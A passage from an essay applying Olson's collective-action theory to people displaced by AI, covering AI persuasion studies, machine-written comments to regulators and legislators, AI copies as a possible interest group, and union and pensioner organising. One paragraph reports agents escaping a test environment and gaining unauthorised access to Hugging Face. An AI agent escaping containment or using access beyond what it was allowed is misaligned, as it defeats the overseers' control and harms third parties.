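However, changing members' opinions may not make them pay dues. Olson assumed that members already agreed, and he still expected them not to pay. The last experiment comes closer to testing this, because participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Participants were giving away money they had just received, in a study that paid them to talk. About four and a half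 months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The effect on opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. An association that needs dues every year would therefore have to keep persuading its members.

Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals. They also warn that companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. Displaced people would be especially vulnerable, since they might have to recruit supporters using models rented from the companies they wanted to tax. Models that anyone can download and run would reduce that dependence, if they were good enough.

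### Comments and letters written by machines

American agencies must invite anyone to comment on most new rules. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, had a language model write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who were shown a sample did no better than chance at telling them from human ones. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew his comments. Language models have improved greatly since.

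An older case shows that both sides can use cheap automation. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and it went on to repeal the rule. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign for repeal that produced 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student who supported the rule submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

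Legislators also have trouble spotting machine-written letters. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails, some written by GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to about 7,000 state legislators. Legislators answered the machine-written emails only slightly less often than the human-written ones.

Large groups may be hurt most when letters to legislators take no effort to send. A legislator pays attention to a thousand letters because a thousand people took the trouble to write them. Once AI agents can send them effortlessly, letters no longer show how much anyone cares. Votes, turnout at meetings and donations still do. AI firms are strongest in donations, but people displaced by AI would have an advantage in votes and turnout.

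### AI systems as a group of their own

AI systems can't legally own property or lobby for themselves, so any claim about how they would behave as an interest group is conjecture. But Olson assumed that each member weighs only its own share of the gain, which might not be true of copies of one AI system.

The $1 million campaign brought 40,000 producers $50 million, or $1,250 each. If the producers were 40,000 copies of an AI system that cared only about the group's total gain, each would count the whole $50 million as its own gain, so any copy with $1 million to spend would pay for the campaign alone.

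Copies that each wanted money for themselves might cooperate too. If they run the same program on the same information, they will probably make the same choice. A copy that knows this might conclude that either all pay $25 and gain $1,225 each, or none pays or gains anything. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one copy's payment doesn't cause the others to pay.

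Identical copies of an AI system can still have opposing aims. If each of the 40,000 copies works for a different farmer, with instructions to maximise that farmer's income, they are as likely to free ride as the farmers are. Copies that work for rival companies could also lobby against one another.

Experiments on cooperation among AI agents have had mixed results. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had small groups of agents share resources, such as a lake of fish, that ran out if they took too much. Most models exhausted the resource, and even the best avoided this in barely half of the runs. In a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues, models trained to reason at length often gave less to a common pot than simpler ones did, as Olson would expect of agents that calculate carefully. Long and Teplica (2025) found that telling models the other players were copies of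 themselves changed how much they contributed, but the direction of the change depended on their other instructions. All these tests used small groups and models that are now old.

AI agents have also acted as a group when nobody wanted them to. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae, OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without permission. The agents all belonged to one company, so the incident is little evidence of whether agents working for different companies would cooperate.

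If AI systems ever paid taxes, copies of a system that cared about their combined tax would treat the 49 million bills of $408 in the earlier basic income example as a single bill of $20 billion.

### What could hold displaced people together

Some displaced workers already have organisations. Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* applies Olson's later work to German tax advisers, who earn their living from complicated tax law. AI could take away their income and therefore their money for lobbying. The essay predicts that they will ask for a rule requiring a certified human to approve every tax return an AI prepares. They are well placed to do so because German law requires them to belong to a professional chamber. Such a rule would protect tax advisers at the expense of their customers, including people displaced from other jobs.

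Unions offer a test of what keeps a wider membership together. Until 2018, many American public employees who did not join a union still had to pay it a fee for bargaining on their behalf. After the Supreme Court ended these fees, two of the largest unions lost more than 90 percent of the nonmembers who had been paying them within months, although most full members stayed. Most of these nonmembers had paid only because they had to, as Olson would expect. A union of displaced people would have no employer through which to collect dues or fees.

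The Ghent system, in which funds with close ties to unions pay unemployment benefits with state support, is more promising. Sweden, Denmark and Finland use it, and more than half of Swedish and Danish workers belong to a union, against about a tenth of American workers. When Sweden's government sharply raised the funds' fees in 2007, union membership fell from 77 percent of employees to 71 percent in two years, even though workers could legally join a fund without joining a union. The system keeps many unemployed people inside organisations that working members pay for and run, so it would be much weaker if few members had wages.

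Pensioners have no employer either, and AARP recruits them much as the Farm Bureau recruits suburban drivers. It began in 1958, after its founder arranged health insurance for retired teachers. Royalties on insurance and other products sold under its name now bring in more than three times as much as dues. AARP spent more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023 than Anthropic and OpenAI spent in their record quarters of 2026 combined. A similar association could sell insurance, banking or computing time to people on a basic income, but only once they had the income to spend. AI might also undermine this business, since an assistant that compares every policy on the market would leave less room for a mark-up that pays for lobbying.

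American pensioners got Social Security in 1935, more than twenty years before AARP existed, so AARP can't explain how they won it. But from 1934 Francis Townsend, a retired doctor in California, led a movement for a pension of $200 a month for everyone over 60 who stopped working and spent the money within 30 days. His clubs claimed about two million members at their height. Congress never adopted the plan, but the clubs probably pushed lawmakers towards more generous pensions. The clubs faded as pensions grew. A latent group can evidently organise, at least for some years, when its members hope for a large enough benefit.

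Once a basic income existed, the government could fund an association for its recipients by deducting a levy, as it does for beef and soybeans. A levy of 0.1 percent on a $20,000 annual payment would take $20 from each person. With 900,000 recipients, it would raise $18 million a year, about what Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. American levies on farm products come with a ban on lobbying, and the government could attach the same condition to this one. Governments also helped farmers organise because they needed people in every county to raise output or run programmes. A ministry that sends money straight to bank accounts has much less need for a recipients' association, unless it wants someone to negotiate with when recipients protest.
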